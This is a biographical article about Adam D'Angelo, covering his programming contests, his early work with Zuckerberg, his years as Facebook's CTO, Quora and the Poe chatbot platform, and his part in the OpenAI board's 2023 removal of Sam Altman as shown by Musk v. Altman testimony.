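# Adam D'Angelo: Facebook, Quora, Poe and the OpenAI board

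## Programming contests, Caltech and Facebook, 2001 to 2008

Adam D'Angelo (born 14 August 1984) is an American programmer and entrepreneur. He was chief technology officer of Facebook from November 2006 to June 2008. In June 2009 he and Charlie Cheever, another former Facebook engineer, founded Quora, a question-and-answer website. In December 2022 Quora launched Poe, a platform where people talk to chatbots that run on models from many AI companies. D'Angelo joined the board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in 2018. He was one of the four directors who voted in November 2023 to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the only one of the four who kept his seat when Altman returned. In November 2026 he moved from chief executive of Quora to executive chair. As of December 2026 he holds that post and is a director of OpenAI and of Asana, which makes software for organising a team's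 work.

### Contests and Synapse

D'Angelo went to high school at Phillips Exeter Academy, a boarding school in New Hampshire, where Mark Zuckerberg was a classmate. In 2001 he placed eighth in the USA Computing Olympiad, the contest through which the United States picks its team for the International Olympiad in Informatics. He won a silver medal at the international event in South Korea the following year. Contestants at these olympiads are high-school students who work alone on a few problems, writing programs that must give correct answers on hidden test data within a time limit. The contests therefore reward efficient algorithms far more than large or tidy software.

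He studied computer science at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) from 2002 to 2006. There he competed in the ACM International Collegiate Programming Contest, in which teams of three students share one computer. His team were North American champions in 2003 and reached the world finals in 2003 and 2004, winning silver medals in 2004. In 2005 he co-coached Caltech's finalists and was one of 24 finalists in the algorithm event of the Topcoder Collegiate Challenge, a result that Facebook later included in his executive biography.

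In their last semester at Exeter, D'Angelo and Zuckerberg made Synapse, a music player for the PC. Zuckerberg told Grynbaum, in *Mark E. Zuckerberg ’06*, a 2004 profile for Harvard's student newspaper, that the idea came to him when a playlist ran out and he saw no reason why the computer should not know what to play next. The program tracked what its owner listened to and estimated how much the person liked each song at a given time and which songs the person tended to play near one another. It then built a playlist to match, without the listener having to rate anything.

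In April 2003, Moore (2003) recommended Synapse to readers of the technology forum Slashdot in *Machine Learning and MP3s*. One reader noticed that the program seemed to take account of how long each song played, so that skipping a song would count against that song. Zuckerberg explained in the same discussion that most of the work had gone into the learning component, which he and D'Angelo called the Brain, and that they "threw together" the player around it. They had also released the Brain as a plug-in for Winamp, a popular MP3 player. Another reader complained of waiting ten minutes while Synapse scanned every drive, and then failing to find a Linkin Park album in it. Some later biographies mention other collaborators on Synapse, but Zuckerberg named only D'Angelo.

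Accounts differ on how much the two could have sold it for. Zuckerberg told Grynbaum of offers of up to $1 million and then of about $2 million, and The Harvard Crimson's *Business, Casual*, from February 2005, attributes the larger one to Microsoft. In an earlier Crimson article, quoted by Business Insider, Zuckerberg described a $950,000 offer that required the two to work for the buyer for three years. But the technology site VentureBeat reported in 2008 that there had been no purchase offers, only interest from large companies that wanted to hire the developers. The three-year condition may explain the disagreement, since a purchase on those terms is close to a job offer. The dollar figures all seem to come from Zuckerberg, and no buyer has confirmed one. By the time he and D'Angelo decided to sell, nobody was interested.

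### BuddyZoo

At Caltech, D'Angelo built his own site, BuddyZoo, which came much closer to social networking. AOL Instant Messenger (AIM) was then the standard way for young Americans to chat online, and every user had a "buddy list" of their contacts' screen names. Users uploaded their lists to BuddyZoo, which combined them into a network linking each user to the contacts on their list.

Once the lists were in that form, the site could show users which buddies they shared with a friend and which cliques they belonged to. It also measured their popularity, presumably by counting the lists on which their name appeared. It calculated the degrees of separation between two screen names, meaning the fewest steps from one to the other, and drew a picture of the network. Hundreds of thousands of AIM users tried it, according to David Kirkpatrick's *The Beginning* (2010), the first chapter of his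 company history *The Facebook Effect*. D'Angelo never tried to turn it into a business and eventually let it die.

D'Angelo launched BuddyZoo during his first year at Caltech, between autumn 2002 and summer 2003. In a passage about the summer of 2003, Kirkpatrick writes that D'Angelo launched it "the previous year" from his Caltech dorm room, and D'Angelo did not start at Caltech until autumn 2002. Some biographies date the site to 2004, but an archived copy exists from 28 October 2003.

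BuddyZoo came before Facebook, which Zuckerberg opened to Harvard students as Thefacebook on 4 February 2004. He and D'Angelo had spent the summer of 2003 in a dormitory at Harvard Business School with another programmer, Kang-Xing Jin. They had undemanding jobs and plenty of time to argue about what software the internet needed next, and Kirkpatrick traces Zuckerberg's interest in social websites to those months. Thefacebook's first home page offered users a visualization of their social network, which BuddyZoo had already offered for AIM.

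Zuckerberg did not directly connect the two under oath. When a lawyer asked him in April 2006 what he had pulled together to come up with Facebook, he named his Harvard sites Course Match and Facemash, then Synapse, and said he was sure there were other things. The exchange is in *Zuckerberg Deposition* (2015), a transcript from the legal fight with ConnectU. ConnectU's founders had accused him of taking their idea, so he had little reason to volunteer other influences. D'Angelo's influence on the idea is plausible, and the best evidence for it is Kirkpatrick's account of that summer.

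### Early Facebook and Wirehog

Zuckerberg testified that he wrote Facebook's initial code alone, and when the lawyer asked who the co-founders were, he listed Dustin Moskovitz, Chris Hughes and Eduardo Saverin. His testimony does not support VentureBeat's description of D'Angelo as one of the original co-founders. D'Angelo became involved a little later, around March 2004, when he began helping Moskovitz from Caltech with the programming needed to add new universities. Each one took about half a day of working out the format of its email addresses so that only its members could register, loading its courses and dormitories, and setting up a separate database. Moskovitz had taught himself to program for the job and was learning from both Zuckerberg and D'Angelo.

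The bigger collaboration of that year was Wirehog, a file-sharing program that D'Angelo, Zuckerberg and the Harvard student Andrew McCollum wrote over the summer in Palo Alto, California. D'Angelo was part of the reason for the location. He did not want to travel far from Caltech, as The Harvard Crimson reported, and Zuckerberg figured that he could bring him up to Palo Alto. (VentureBeat puts the move in 2005, a year late.)

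A student who installed Wirehog chose which files to share, and friends on Thefacebook could browse and download them directly from that student's computer, without a central server. Wirehog connected only people who knew each other, whereas Kazaa, the best-known file-sharing program of the time, let people search the computers of strangers worldwide. The technical obstacle was firewalls, which block incoming connections. Zuckerberg told Seward (*Facebook Creator To Debut Wirehog*, 2004) that the programmers had found several "tricks" for getting around them, but a reporter who tried the test version from behind the Crimson's firewall ran into several problems.

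Wirehog became available by invitation in October 2004 and officially opened at Harvard and Stanford on 14 November. By that evening, according to Zuckerberg's figures in *Hundreds Flock to Download Wirehog* (Seward, 2004), more than 1,200 students had downloaded it and about two-thirds of users had made at least one file available. The Duke Chronicle's *Thefacebook.com adds file sharing* (2005) reported that by March 2005 Wirehog had added only Columbia, Yale and Dartmouth, with students elsewhere joining by invitation. Thefacebook had 1.5 million users by then. One Duke student had used Wirehog only once, to listen to a friend's song.

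McCollum told the Duke paper that direct transfers between friends entirely removed the "legal morass" of file sharing. This was optimistic, since sending an album directly to a friend still copies it, and an official of the Motion Picture Association of America had already told Seward that no file-sharing program was necessarily immune from a lawsuit. The Brown Daily Herald's *Thefacebook.com releases peer file-sharing network* (2005) introduces McCollum as Wirehog's founder, chief executive and president, while the Harvard and Duke papers name all three students as its creators. None of these papers identifies which part of the code was D'Angelo's.

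### Titles and work at Facebook

Some accounts start D'Angelo's Facebook career in 2004, presumably because of this informal help and the summer in Palo Alto. The most exact dates come from Asana's *Adam D'Angelo*, his biography as a director there, which lists senior roles at Facebook from June 2005 to June 2008, including chief technology officer from November 2006. These dates are preferable because Asana went public in 2020 and has had to give investors an accurate account of its directors' careers. The dates also mean that he joined Facebook a year before he finished his degree.

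The Berggruen Institute's *Adam D'Angelo*, a short biography of the kind people usually supply themselves, has the fullest list of what he built. As an engineer he built the initial infrastructure for News Feed and for ad targeting and delivery, and he worked on making the site faster and able to handle more users. News Feed, which Facebook introduced in September 2006, shows users a running list of their friends' activity when they log in. Before it, users had to visit each friend's profile to see what had changed. The software has to collect the recent actions of all of a user's friends and choose which ones to show, for millions of users at once. Ad targeting is a related selection problem, in which the software matches advertisements to users based on the data the site has about them.

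He then led the team behind Facebook Platform, a set of tools that let outside programmers build on Facebook's data. From August 2006 their software could read a user's profile and list of friends, with the user's permission, and from May 2007 they could run whole applications inside Facebook's own pages. BuddyZoo users had needed to upload their lists by hand, but a similar program on Platform could have requested them. The Berggruen biography places this job before his promotion to chief technology officer, but VentureBeat still listed platform development among his duties in May 2008, so he seems to have kept it after the promotion. By then he also oversaw the data teams, the design and architecture of new products, and the expansion of the infrastructure.

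D'Angelo held the title of chief technology officer at Facebook from November 2006. Biographies often call him the company's first, but that is less certain. Kirkpatrick writes that Moskovitz would "effectively" do that job for years, which suggests that D'Angelo took over work somebody else had been doing, whatever Moskovitz's formal title was. Neither Asana nor the Berggruen Institute calls D'Angelo the first.

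His time as vice president of engineering is harder to date, because the Berggruen biography gives the title without dates. When he left, Facebook told Boulton (2008), in *Facebook CTO Leaves No Replacement Expected*, that it would not appoint another chief technology officer and was looking for a vice president of engineering instead. So there was probably no separate vice president of engineering in May 2008. Either D'Angelo was covering both roles, or he had held the vice presidency earlier and nobody had filled it since. Bret Taylor became the next chief technology officer in 2010, according to Adweek's *Facebook CTO leaving company to build future start-up*. Taylor and D'Angelo served together on OpenAI's board in 2023.

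### Departure

News of D'Angelo's exit broke on 11 May 2008, when he was 23. Facebook had more than 100 million monthly users and had just borrowed $100 million to pay for infrastructure, which he was responsible for. VentureBeat heard that he was tired and burnt out, and a person familiar with the company's plans told Boulton the same. That person also said D'Angelo needed time off and had not said he was joining another company. A source told the journalist Kara Swisher that his responsibilities no longer fitted his "skills and interests". In a letter to staff that Swisher obtained, D'Angelo promised to remain an enthusiastic supporter of the company.

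Cantor (2008), in *Zuckerberg Pal Quits as Facebook CTO*, also mentions rumours of growing tension with Zuckerberg, and Boulton cites a blog's claim that the arrival of Sheryl Sandberg from Google as chief operating officer had caused dissension among the executives who were programmers. Neither rumour was backed by a named source or a specific incident. The burnout story also rests on anonymous sources, but two outlets carried it, and it fits D'Angelo's situation as a contest programmer who by 23 was managing several teams at one of the fastest-growing companies in the world.

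In December 2008 he joined the board of Asana, which Moskovitz had co-founded after leaving Facebook, and he was an early investor in it. He was later an early adviser to Instagram, the photo-sharing app that Facebook bought in 2012.

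## Quora and Poe, 2009 to 2026

D'Angelo and Charlie Cheever founded Quora in June 2009, a year after D'Angelo left Facebook. Cheever had come to Facebook from Amazon, and the two had done most of the critical programming for Facebook Platform. D'Angelo thought the internet had many question-and-answer sites but no really good one, according to AllTopStartups (2011), a blog about new companies. Quora began a private test in December 2009 and opened to the public on 21 June 2010.

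### How Quora works

Questions on Quora have no owner, unlike those on older sites such as Yahoo Answers, where a question belonged to whoever asked it and people asked the same thing over and over. Any user can reword a Quora question, and the company wants a single page for each one, which it calls the "canonical" question, so that all the answers are in one place. Answers belong to their writers and carry their names, although VentureBeat noted in 2012 that other people could edit those too.

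Quora readers vote answers up or down, and software uses the votes to decide which answer goes at the top. The method resembles PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages and which gives more weight to links from pages that themselves score highly. Quora presumably gives more weight to votes from people whose own answers have done well.

To get questions answered, Quora lets users send a question to someone they think could answer it, and its software shows people questions based on the topics they follow. Choosing which questions to show each person is close to the problem D'Angelo had worked on with News Feed. He told Semafor in April 2023 that Quora used almost no machine learning in its first year and began using it in 2011 to rank each user's feed.

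Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales, Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton all answered questions on the early site. By late December 2010 traffic was spiking to five or ten times its usual level and overloading the servers. Quora required users to give their real names. From 2012 it chose about 150 "Top Writers" a year, who got invitations to events and gifts such as books and branded clothes.

Marc Bodnick, who ran the business side and moderation, told Fortune (2014) that Quora wanted to be an "evergreen library". It had banned image memes because they went out of date quickly and did not answer anyone's question.

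### Funding and control

Investors' view of Quora rose for nine years and then fell sharply.

| Date | Raised | Valuation | Main investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | $11 million | $86 million | Benchmark |
| May 2012 | $50 million | $400 million | Peter Thiel, D'Angelo |
| April 2014 | $80 million | about $900 million | Tiger Global |
| April 2017 | $85 million | $1.8 billion | Collaborative Fund, Y Combinator |
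| May 2019 | $60 million (not yet final) | $2 billion | Valor Equity Partners |
| January 2024 | $75 million | $500 million | Andreessen Horowitz |

D'Angelo himself put in $20 million of the $50 million Quora raised in 2012, according to The Next Web's *Quora picks up $50 million at a $400 million valuation* (2012). At that valuation, his $20 million bought roughly 5% of the company, on top of the stake he already had as a founder. Four months later, Cheever gave up his role in running Quora and became an adviser. D'Angelo kept a high degree of control from then on.

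In May 2014, Sam Altman announced that Y Combinator would invest in Quora and that Quora, by then five years old, would join its summer group. Altman was president of Y Combinator, which invests in very young companies and trains their founders in groups. In *Quora in the next YC batch*, he called the investment an experiment, since the firm had never funded a company so far along, and added that "Adam D'Angelo is awesome". D'Angelo joined the board of OpenAI, which Altman had co-founded, in 2018.

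Quora showed no advertising until April 2016, when it began a small test with Uber as the first advertiser. D'Angelo said in an interview published by GLOBIS Insights that advertisers pay to appear on a specific question or topic, much as on other self-service advertising sites. Collaborative Fund's *Sharing A Wealth of Knowledge*, which announced the firm's largest investment to date, put Quora's audience at 190 million people a month in 2017, and Quora reported 300 million in September 2018.

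Quora's $2 billion valuation in 2019 was 100 times its 2018 revenue, according to Axios (2019), which cited the technology site Recode. That makes revenue about $20 million, or roughly seven cents a year for each monthly visitor. Several investors turned the deal down because of Quora's poor record of making money. In January 2020 the company, which had employed around 200 people the year before, laid off staff in the San Francisco Bay Area and New York. D'Angelo did not say how many. He wanted to scale the organisation "in a financially responsible way", according to HRNxt's *Q&A-based startup Quora announces layoffs* (2020).

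The 2024 round cut the valuation to a quarter of its 2019 level. Silicon Republic reported that D'Angelo blamed rising interest rates and the higher cost of capital. Analytics India Magazine quotes him telling users that Quora was "happy to finally be marked to this new market". Interest rates are a reasonable explanation for part of the drop, because a price of 100 times revenue depends on profits far in the future, and higher rates make those profits worth less today. But rates probably do not fully explain why the new valuation was only 25% above the one from 2012, even though Quora had raised at least $240 million in between.

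### The 2018 breach and the quality of answers

In December 2018 Quora announced that intruders had accessed data from about 100 million accounts. The data included names, email addresses, encrypted passwords and information from social networks that users had linked to Quora. It also included access tokens, which let one site act on a user's account at another, so the breach could affect accounts beyond Quora. D'Angelo wrote that most of the content was already public but that the compromise of private information "is serious". Some affected users had probably forgotten they had an account, since many had signed up years earlier or through a linked social network without noticing. Users filed a class action in federal court in California.

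The complaint that Quora's answers got worse is harder to measure. Jacob Stern in The Atlantic and Nitish Pahwa in Slate both argued this at length in 2024. Stern found that many questions were junk or provocations, and that the site tended to show the worst material first. Pahwa described a site full of trolls and spam.

Both critics traced the decline to decisions by the company, and the dates give them some support:

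- In August 2017 Quora removed the field in which people could add details to a question. This helped to keep one general page per question, but it made personal or technical questions hard to ask.
- In April 2018 it started the Partner Program, which paid selected users for asking questions that drew traffic. The obvious way to earn more was to ask more, and some people automated it. Quora closed the program in English in September 2022 and in other languages in March 2023.
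- In April 2021 it dropped the real-name rule, which had been one of the few signals of whether a writer knew the subject.

Pahwa also suggested that Quora had cut moderation to save money. Users had complained for years that the automated system flagged harmless links while leaving up harassment and false answers. In 2023 Meta, Facebook's parent company, named Quora among the targets of a Chinese government influence operation.

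D'Angelo's comments from a year before these articles partly support the critics. He told Semafor that a business that depends on advertising can become "misaligned with your user's interests", which is roughly Stern's argument about Quora. He also said that Quora could often find the best expert in the world to answer a question. These claims can both be true, because Quora can get excellent answers to some questions while still filling the feed with bad ones.

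Contrary Research's *Quora*, a profile of the company, gives more than 400 million users as of August 2025, well above the 2018 figure. A 2024 Dailymotion video about who still used Quora described the anecdotal evidence as discouraging. Many visitors arrive from a search engine, read one page and leave, so a site can gain readers while losing its best writers.

### The start of Poe

Quora had expected for years that software would one day write answers. In his slides *Knowledge Sharing and AI*, D'Angelo (2019) predicted that AI and knowledge sharing would speed each other up. In early 2022, he and his colleagues decided that language models, which generate text, had become good enough to matter to the company.

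Quora first tried putting AI-written answers on its own site, but this did not work well. D'Angelo told Semafor that the AI wrote about as well as an average human but could not match an expert. However, it could immediately answer a question nobody had asked before, while a person might take two weeks, and it could clarify its answer if the user asked. Both strengths suited a private chat better than a public page, so Quora began building a separate app in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

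D'Angelo announced Poe, short for "Platform for Open Exploration", on 21 December 2022. He limited the test to invited iOS users while Quora worked out how to handle more people (announcement reproduced in Gruber, 2022). The app opened to the public in early February 2023, and a version for desktop browsers followed in March.

Poe had three bots at first. Sage and Dragonfly ran on models from OpenAI, and Claude ran on a model from Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees. (The Hindu credited Sage to both companies.) Sage gave long answers, while Dragonfly was quicker and briefer.

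Joshua Benton asked all three which local news organisations were doing well with digital subscriptions for Nieman Lab's *Is the future about one all-knowing AI or many?* (2023). Dragonfly named the New York Times and the Washington Post, which are national papers. Sage praised two outlets that did not sell subscriptions, and the Hartford Courant, whose latest audited figure was 67 digital subscribers. Claude's answer was the best by far, though some of its numbers were out of date. A user with only one of these bots could not easily have noticed the difference.

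Poe had two other attractions that month. People often couldn't get into ChatGPT because it was at capacity, and even its $20 subscription had a waiting list, but Sage appeared to be much the same and kept working. Poe also offered Claude, which had not been open to the public anywhere else.

### How a message travels through Poe

A user picks a bot from a menu and types a question, as Digital Trends described in 2023. Poe sends the question to the company whose model runs the bot, then displays the reply that the company's computers generate. Quora does not need a large model of its own for this. Later versions let the user add a second bot to a conversation by typing @ and its name, or compare answers from several bots with one click, according to a Quora job advertisement, *Staff Full Stack Software Engineer*.

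Many of Poe's bots are made by users and programmers outside Quora and the AI companies. The simple way to make one is to write instructions, such as to act as a Spanish tutor and correct every mistake, which Poe sends to the model with each message. Programmers can do more by connecting their own software through Poe's API, an interface that lets two programs exchange data. According to Pulse 2.0's *Quora*, Poe had millions of users by January 2024, and users and programmers had made millions of bots.

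Some people use Poe for free and others subscribe, and Quora pays the model companies out of its revenue. Each reply costs money to generate, so Quora loses money on free users, and it can also lose money on subscribers who send long questions to the most expensive models all day. Without giving figures, D'Angelo acknowledged to Semafor that the models were very expensive to operate but said he thought Quora could make the economics work.

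Paying bot makers is another cost for Quora. The payments began in October 2023, and both programmers and people who only wrote instructions could qualify, according to Coinspeaker's *Quora Secures $75M Funding from Andreessen Horowitz to Boost AI Chat Platform*. In April 2024 Quora began letting makers charge for each message. This tied their income to use, which matters if a bot costs its maker money every time somebody writes to it.

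Quora expected to spend most of the $75 million it raised in January 2024 on these payments. Excluding Poe, the company was already taking in more cash than it spent, according to the Ben's Bites newsletter *Quora raises new funding for its AI chatbot platform Poe*. The new money was therefore an investment in Poe alone.

### The case for one interface, and its weak point

D'Angelo compared Poe to a web browser. He argued that just as website developers want their sites to work in every browser, AI companies should want their models on Poe, because it would bring them more customers. He had noticed that many AI companies were very good at research but had little experience making consumer products. Poe would handle the apps, design and social features for them.

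The argument for Poe only works if there are many good models, because nobody would need a choice of models if one were the best at everything. D'Angelo told Semafor that he did not expect a single winner, since chips were getting more efficient, more funding was available and there were more open-source models, which anyone could download and run. In *Investing in Quora and Poe* (2024), David George, a partner at Quora's investor Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that the sheer number of models excited people in technology but was daunting for the average consumer. SiliconANGLE's *Quora raises $75M, led by a16z, for its Poe AI chatbot creator* (2024) contrasted Poe's approach with that of the companies racing to build bigger models.

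Unlike a browser maker, which does not pay a website each time somebody opens a page, Quora has to pay for the replies on Poe, and the companies it pays sell subscriptions to the same people. OpenAI can offer ChatGPT at the cost of running it, while Quora must pay OpenAI's price and cover its own expenses. Someone who only wants ChatGPT therefore has little reason to use Poe. It better suits people who would otherwise pay for two or three subscriptions, or who want a bot that exists only there.

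D'Angelo saw some of this coming. He said in the same interview that OpenAI would eventually learn to make consumer products, though he doubted that every AI company could. OpenAI then opened a store for custom chatbots in the week that Quora announced its new funding, which put it in competition with Poe's bot makers too. (His seat on OpenAI's board also led to the charge that Poe gave him a conflict of interest.)

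His forecast about the number of models has held up. In 2026 Poe offered models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, among others. But the growth in models has helped Poe less than he hoped, because people can go straight to the companies that make them. Poe's advantages in February 2023 were temporary, since ChatGPT stopped turning users away and Anthropic opened Claude to the public. The web analytics firm Semrush estimated that Poe's website received about 8 million visits in August 2026. That excludes the mobile apps, but it is a small number for a product that D'Angelo hoped would become the general way to access AI.

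### Layoffs and a new chief executive

In June 2026 D'Angelo announced layoffs in a post on the Quora Blog. Laffaz's *Quora Cuts Staff Across Teams as CEO Pushes AI Platform Poe* quotes much of the post. The question-and-answer site was profitable, generated cash and had been helping to pay for Poe's growth, but D'Angelo wrote that "it was time for Poe to stand on its own financially". The layoffs affected the teams that built Poe, as well as sales and administrative staff who served both products. He did not say how many people lost their jobs.

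The post is the clearest evidence on whether Poe's economics worked. D'Angelo had expected them to in April 2023, but more than three years and a $75 million investment later, Poe still could not pay for its own growth. It did not necessarily lose money on each subscriber, since a company can earn a little on every customer and still spend more than that on finding new ones. D'Angelo presented the change as a way to keep both products independent, with smaller teams and more use of AI in each. It also meant that Poe would compete with much richer companies on a smaller budget.

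In November 2026 John Peacock succeeded D'Angelo as chief executive, which Quora announced in a blog post titled *Welcome John Peacock as Quora CEO*. D'Angelo, who had led the company for 17 years, became executive chair, a post that usually combines leading the board with some role in running the business.

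## The OpenAI board and the removal of Sam Altman, 2018 to 2023

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit with no shareholders. In 2018 it incorporated a for-profit business and moved nearly all its staff there, according to Fortune (2023). The nonprofit kept control because its directors were in charge of a company that controlled the business in which Microsoft and others invested.

OpenAI's investors could not vote out its directors, as shareholders in an ordinary company can. They bought a right to a share of the profits up to a cap, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, quotes a legal filing on OpenAI and Microsoft's 2023 agreement to split profits. Microsoft would get 49% and the nonprofit only 2% until the outside investors had received everything due to them. The nonprofit's directors therefore had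 complete control of a business whose early profits would go almost entirely to others.

D'Angelo joined OpenAI's board in 2018, the year Elon Musk, a co-founder and the main early donor, left it. Altman probably influenced the appointment, because he had known D'Angelo since at least 2014, when Y Combinator invested in Quora. On joining, D'Angelo called work towards general AI important and underappreciated. He was an independent director, meaning he did not work for OpenAI.

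### Four votes out of six

The board had nine members at the start of 2023. Three left during the year: Reid Hoffman, an investor who had co-founded a rival AI company; Shivon Zilis, an associate of Musk; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. Of the remaining six, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. The independent directors were D'Angelo, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, an AI policy expert at Georgetown University.

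OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of the directors remove any director by written consent, without a meeting or a warning. With six directors on the board, a majority was four. Altman and Brockman were not going to vote against themselves, so the other four all had to agree. If Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd had still been on the board, the four would have needed a fifth vote from one of them.

New appointments could have changed this. Four votes would still have been enough on a board of seven, but a board of eight would have required five. The board tried and failed to expand for much of 2023. It considered four AI safety researchers, Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Toner testified that Altman stalled and generally proposed people with a background in commercial start-ups.

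### The evidence from Musk v. Altman

Toner gave that testimony in Musk v. Altman, the source of most of what is publicly known about D'Angelo's part in the removal. Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit's mission. In January 2026 the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence, and the trial began in Oakland, California, in late April. On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not have to decide whether Altman had misled his board.

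D'Angelo does not appear to have testified at the trial. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* lists ten witnesses from the first two weeks, including Toner, McCauley and Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023, but not D'Angelo. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) and the Associated Press's reports from the third week, when Sutskever and Altman testified, do not mention him either. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo put it to Altman that four people had testified that Altman had lied to, misled or deceived them. The Mendocino Voice names them as Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley. Three of the four directors who voted for the removal therefore explained themselves to the jury, while D'Angelo's reasons have to be inferred from what his colleagues said about him.

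### D'Angelo's record as a director

Toner testified that D'Angelo became a more engaged director after OpenAI demonstrated its GPT-4 model to the board in summer 2022. She thought he took the job more seriously because the technology seemed to be advancing.

In April 2023 Altman emailed the board that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and that it seemed D'Angelo needed to step down. Poe had opened to the public two months earlier. Toner was surprised, because the directors had already discussed conflicts at length and decided that a director could not be closely involved with a company that trained advanced language models to compete with OpenAI's. Quora did not train such models and paid to use other companies' models, including OpenAI's.

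When Toner pointed this out, Brockman gave a different reason, writing that communication inside OpenAI was difficult because D'Angelo was both a customer and a director. Toner persuaded Altman to talk to D'Angelo first. She later learned that Altman had either not had the conversation or had told D'Angelo only that he disliked Poe's use of Anthropic's models. She concluded that Altman and Brockman had been looking for an excuse to remove a director who was supervising them more closely.

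This account comes from someone who later voted to dismiss Altman, and Brockman's complaint had some merit, since an employee may find it hard to refuse a request from a customer who also sits on the board. But the reason for removing D'Angelo changed once Toner challenged it, and Altman dropped the matter.

According to other testimony, founders and investors at a dinner asked D'Angelo about the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in young companies and gave them help from OpenAI's engineers. They asked whether the fund was fair to OpenAI's own investors, who might not share in its gains. D'Angelo emailed the board to find out how the fund worked, and the directors learned from the replies that Altman owned it. Altman had not told them, although he was supposed to have no financial interest in OpenAI.

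D'Angelo also joined Toner and McCauley in objecting when Altman wanted to donate several hundred thousand dollars to Hurd's election campaign. Altman still expected Hurd to return to the board, and the three thought a donation to a future director was very inappropriate. Altman did not make the donation.

### Sutskever's memo

In autumn 2023 Sutskever told the three independent directors that he had lost trust in Altman. The Associated Press reported that Toner described this approach as a starting point for the decision to remove Altman. Sutskever then sent the directors a 52-page memo, which he began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Because he feared a leak, he used a form of email that disappears after it is read. He did not send the memo to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions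 go away.

In a deposition on 1 October 2025, Molo asked Sutskever which independent directors had requested the memo. Sutskever answered that it was "most likely Adam D'Angelo", who had asked something like whether Sutskever had screenshots. A few questions later, he said that either D'Angelo or all three independent directors had asked him to collect screenshots, and that he did not remember which. His testimony is decent evidence that D'Angelo asked for the memo, but not that he did so alone. Sutskever had already made his complaint when the request came, so D'Angelo was asking for proof and did not start the campaign against Altman.

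The evidence had weaknesses. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. The memo also claims that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer. Sutskever never checked with Lightcap. He told OpenAI's lawyer that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and said the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced.

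Murati later supported one of the memo's more serious points under oath. She testified that Altman had told her GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of the model, did not need to go through the safety board that reviewed releases. McCauley named this among the reasons for the removal and said that the directors had seen screenshots of it. She agreed to five others:

- The board had failed to add independent members and an AI safety expert.
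- Altman had said the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4.
- He had not disclosed a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without a safety review.
- He had not told the board about ChatGPT before its release.
- He had falsely claimed that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board.

Altman disputed the accusation of dishonesty. He told the jury there had been "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

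In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in The New Yorker that described about 70 pages of material Sutskever and others had compiled at the board's request. That page count may include a separate memo about Brockman that Sutskever sent to the board. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes Farrow and Marantz's verdict on the memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic: "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

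### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman on a video call. He testified that he was completely shocked and warned the directors that announcing the dismissal in a blog post would cause chaos. They replied that it was too late to stop, Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom. The post, which the legal scholars Fan and Nguyen quote, accused Altman of not being "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. The directors also took Brockman off the board, and he resigned from the company within hours.

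Murati became interim chief executive. By Sunday she intended to rehire Altman and Brockman, and she discussed the plan with D'Angelo. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was mediating between Altman and the board. But the directors decided against bringing Altman back and gave the job to Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming site Twitch. Two other technology executives, Nat Friedman and Alexandr Wang, had reportedly turned them down, and Amodei had rejected the idea of merging OpenAI with Anthropic.

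The Information called D'Angelo one of the central figures in the standoff and suggested that his stubbornness might be prolonging it. An anonymous former Quora employee told the publication that no one at Quora had ever talked him out of a position. This is one person's opinion of how he behaved at a different company, and D'Angelo agreed to Altman's return within days.

On Monday 20 November, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board did. Microsoft had offered Altman and Brockman jobs that day, so the staff had somewhere to go. The crisis also threatened a sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Lightcap estimated that paying employees for their equity would cost at least $25 billion if they moved to Microsoft.

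Sutskever also signed the letter. He testified that he changed sides because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed. With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, so D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley still had a majority without him. But if D'Angelo had also changed sides, the board would have split two against two, and Toner and McCauley could not have appointed anyone or rejected a deal on their own.

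The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive, but he and Brockman did not regain their board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. The new directors were Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive who had been Facebook's chief technology officer after D'Angelo, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary (Fortune, 2023).

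### Why D'Angelo stayed

Altman had demanded that everyone who voted against him resign, so keeping D'Angelo was a concession. According to The New Yorker, the departing directors insisted on an investigation of the allegations in return for giving up their seats, and pressed for a board that could oversee it. If all four directors who voted against Altman had left, nobody on the new board would have known firsthand why the old one had removed him.

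D'Angelo was probably the easiest of the four for Altman's side to accept. Sutskever had publicly apologised for his part, so he could hardly represent the directors who still stood by the decision. Toner had published an article in October that Sutskever remembered as criticising OpenAI and praising Anthropic, and he had at one point supported removing her. Sutskever also testified that when executives told the board OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, she answered that this could be consistent with the company's mission. McCauley had less experience than D'Angelo of running a large technology company, and fewer ties to the investors who wanted Altman back.

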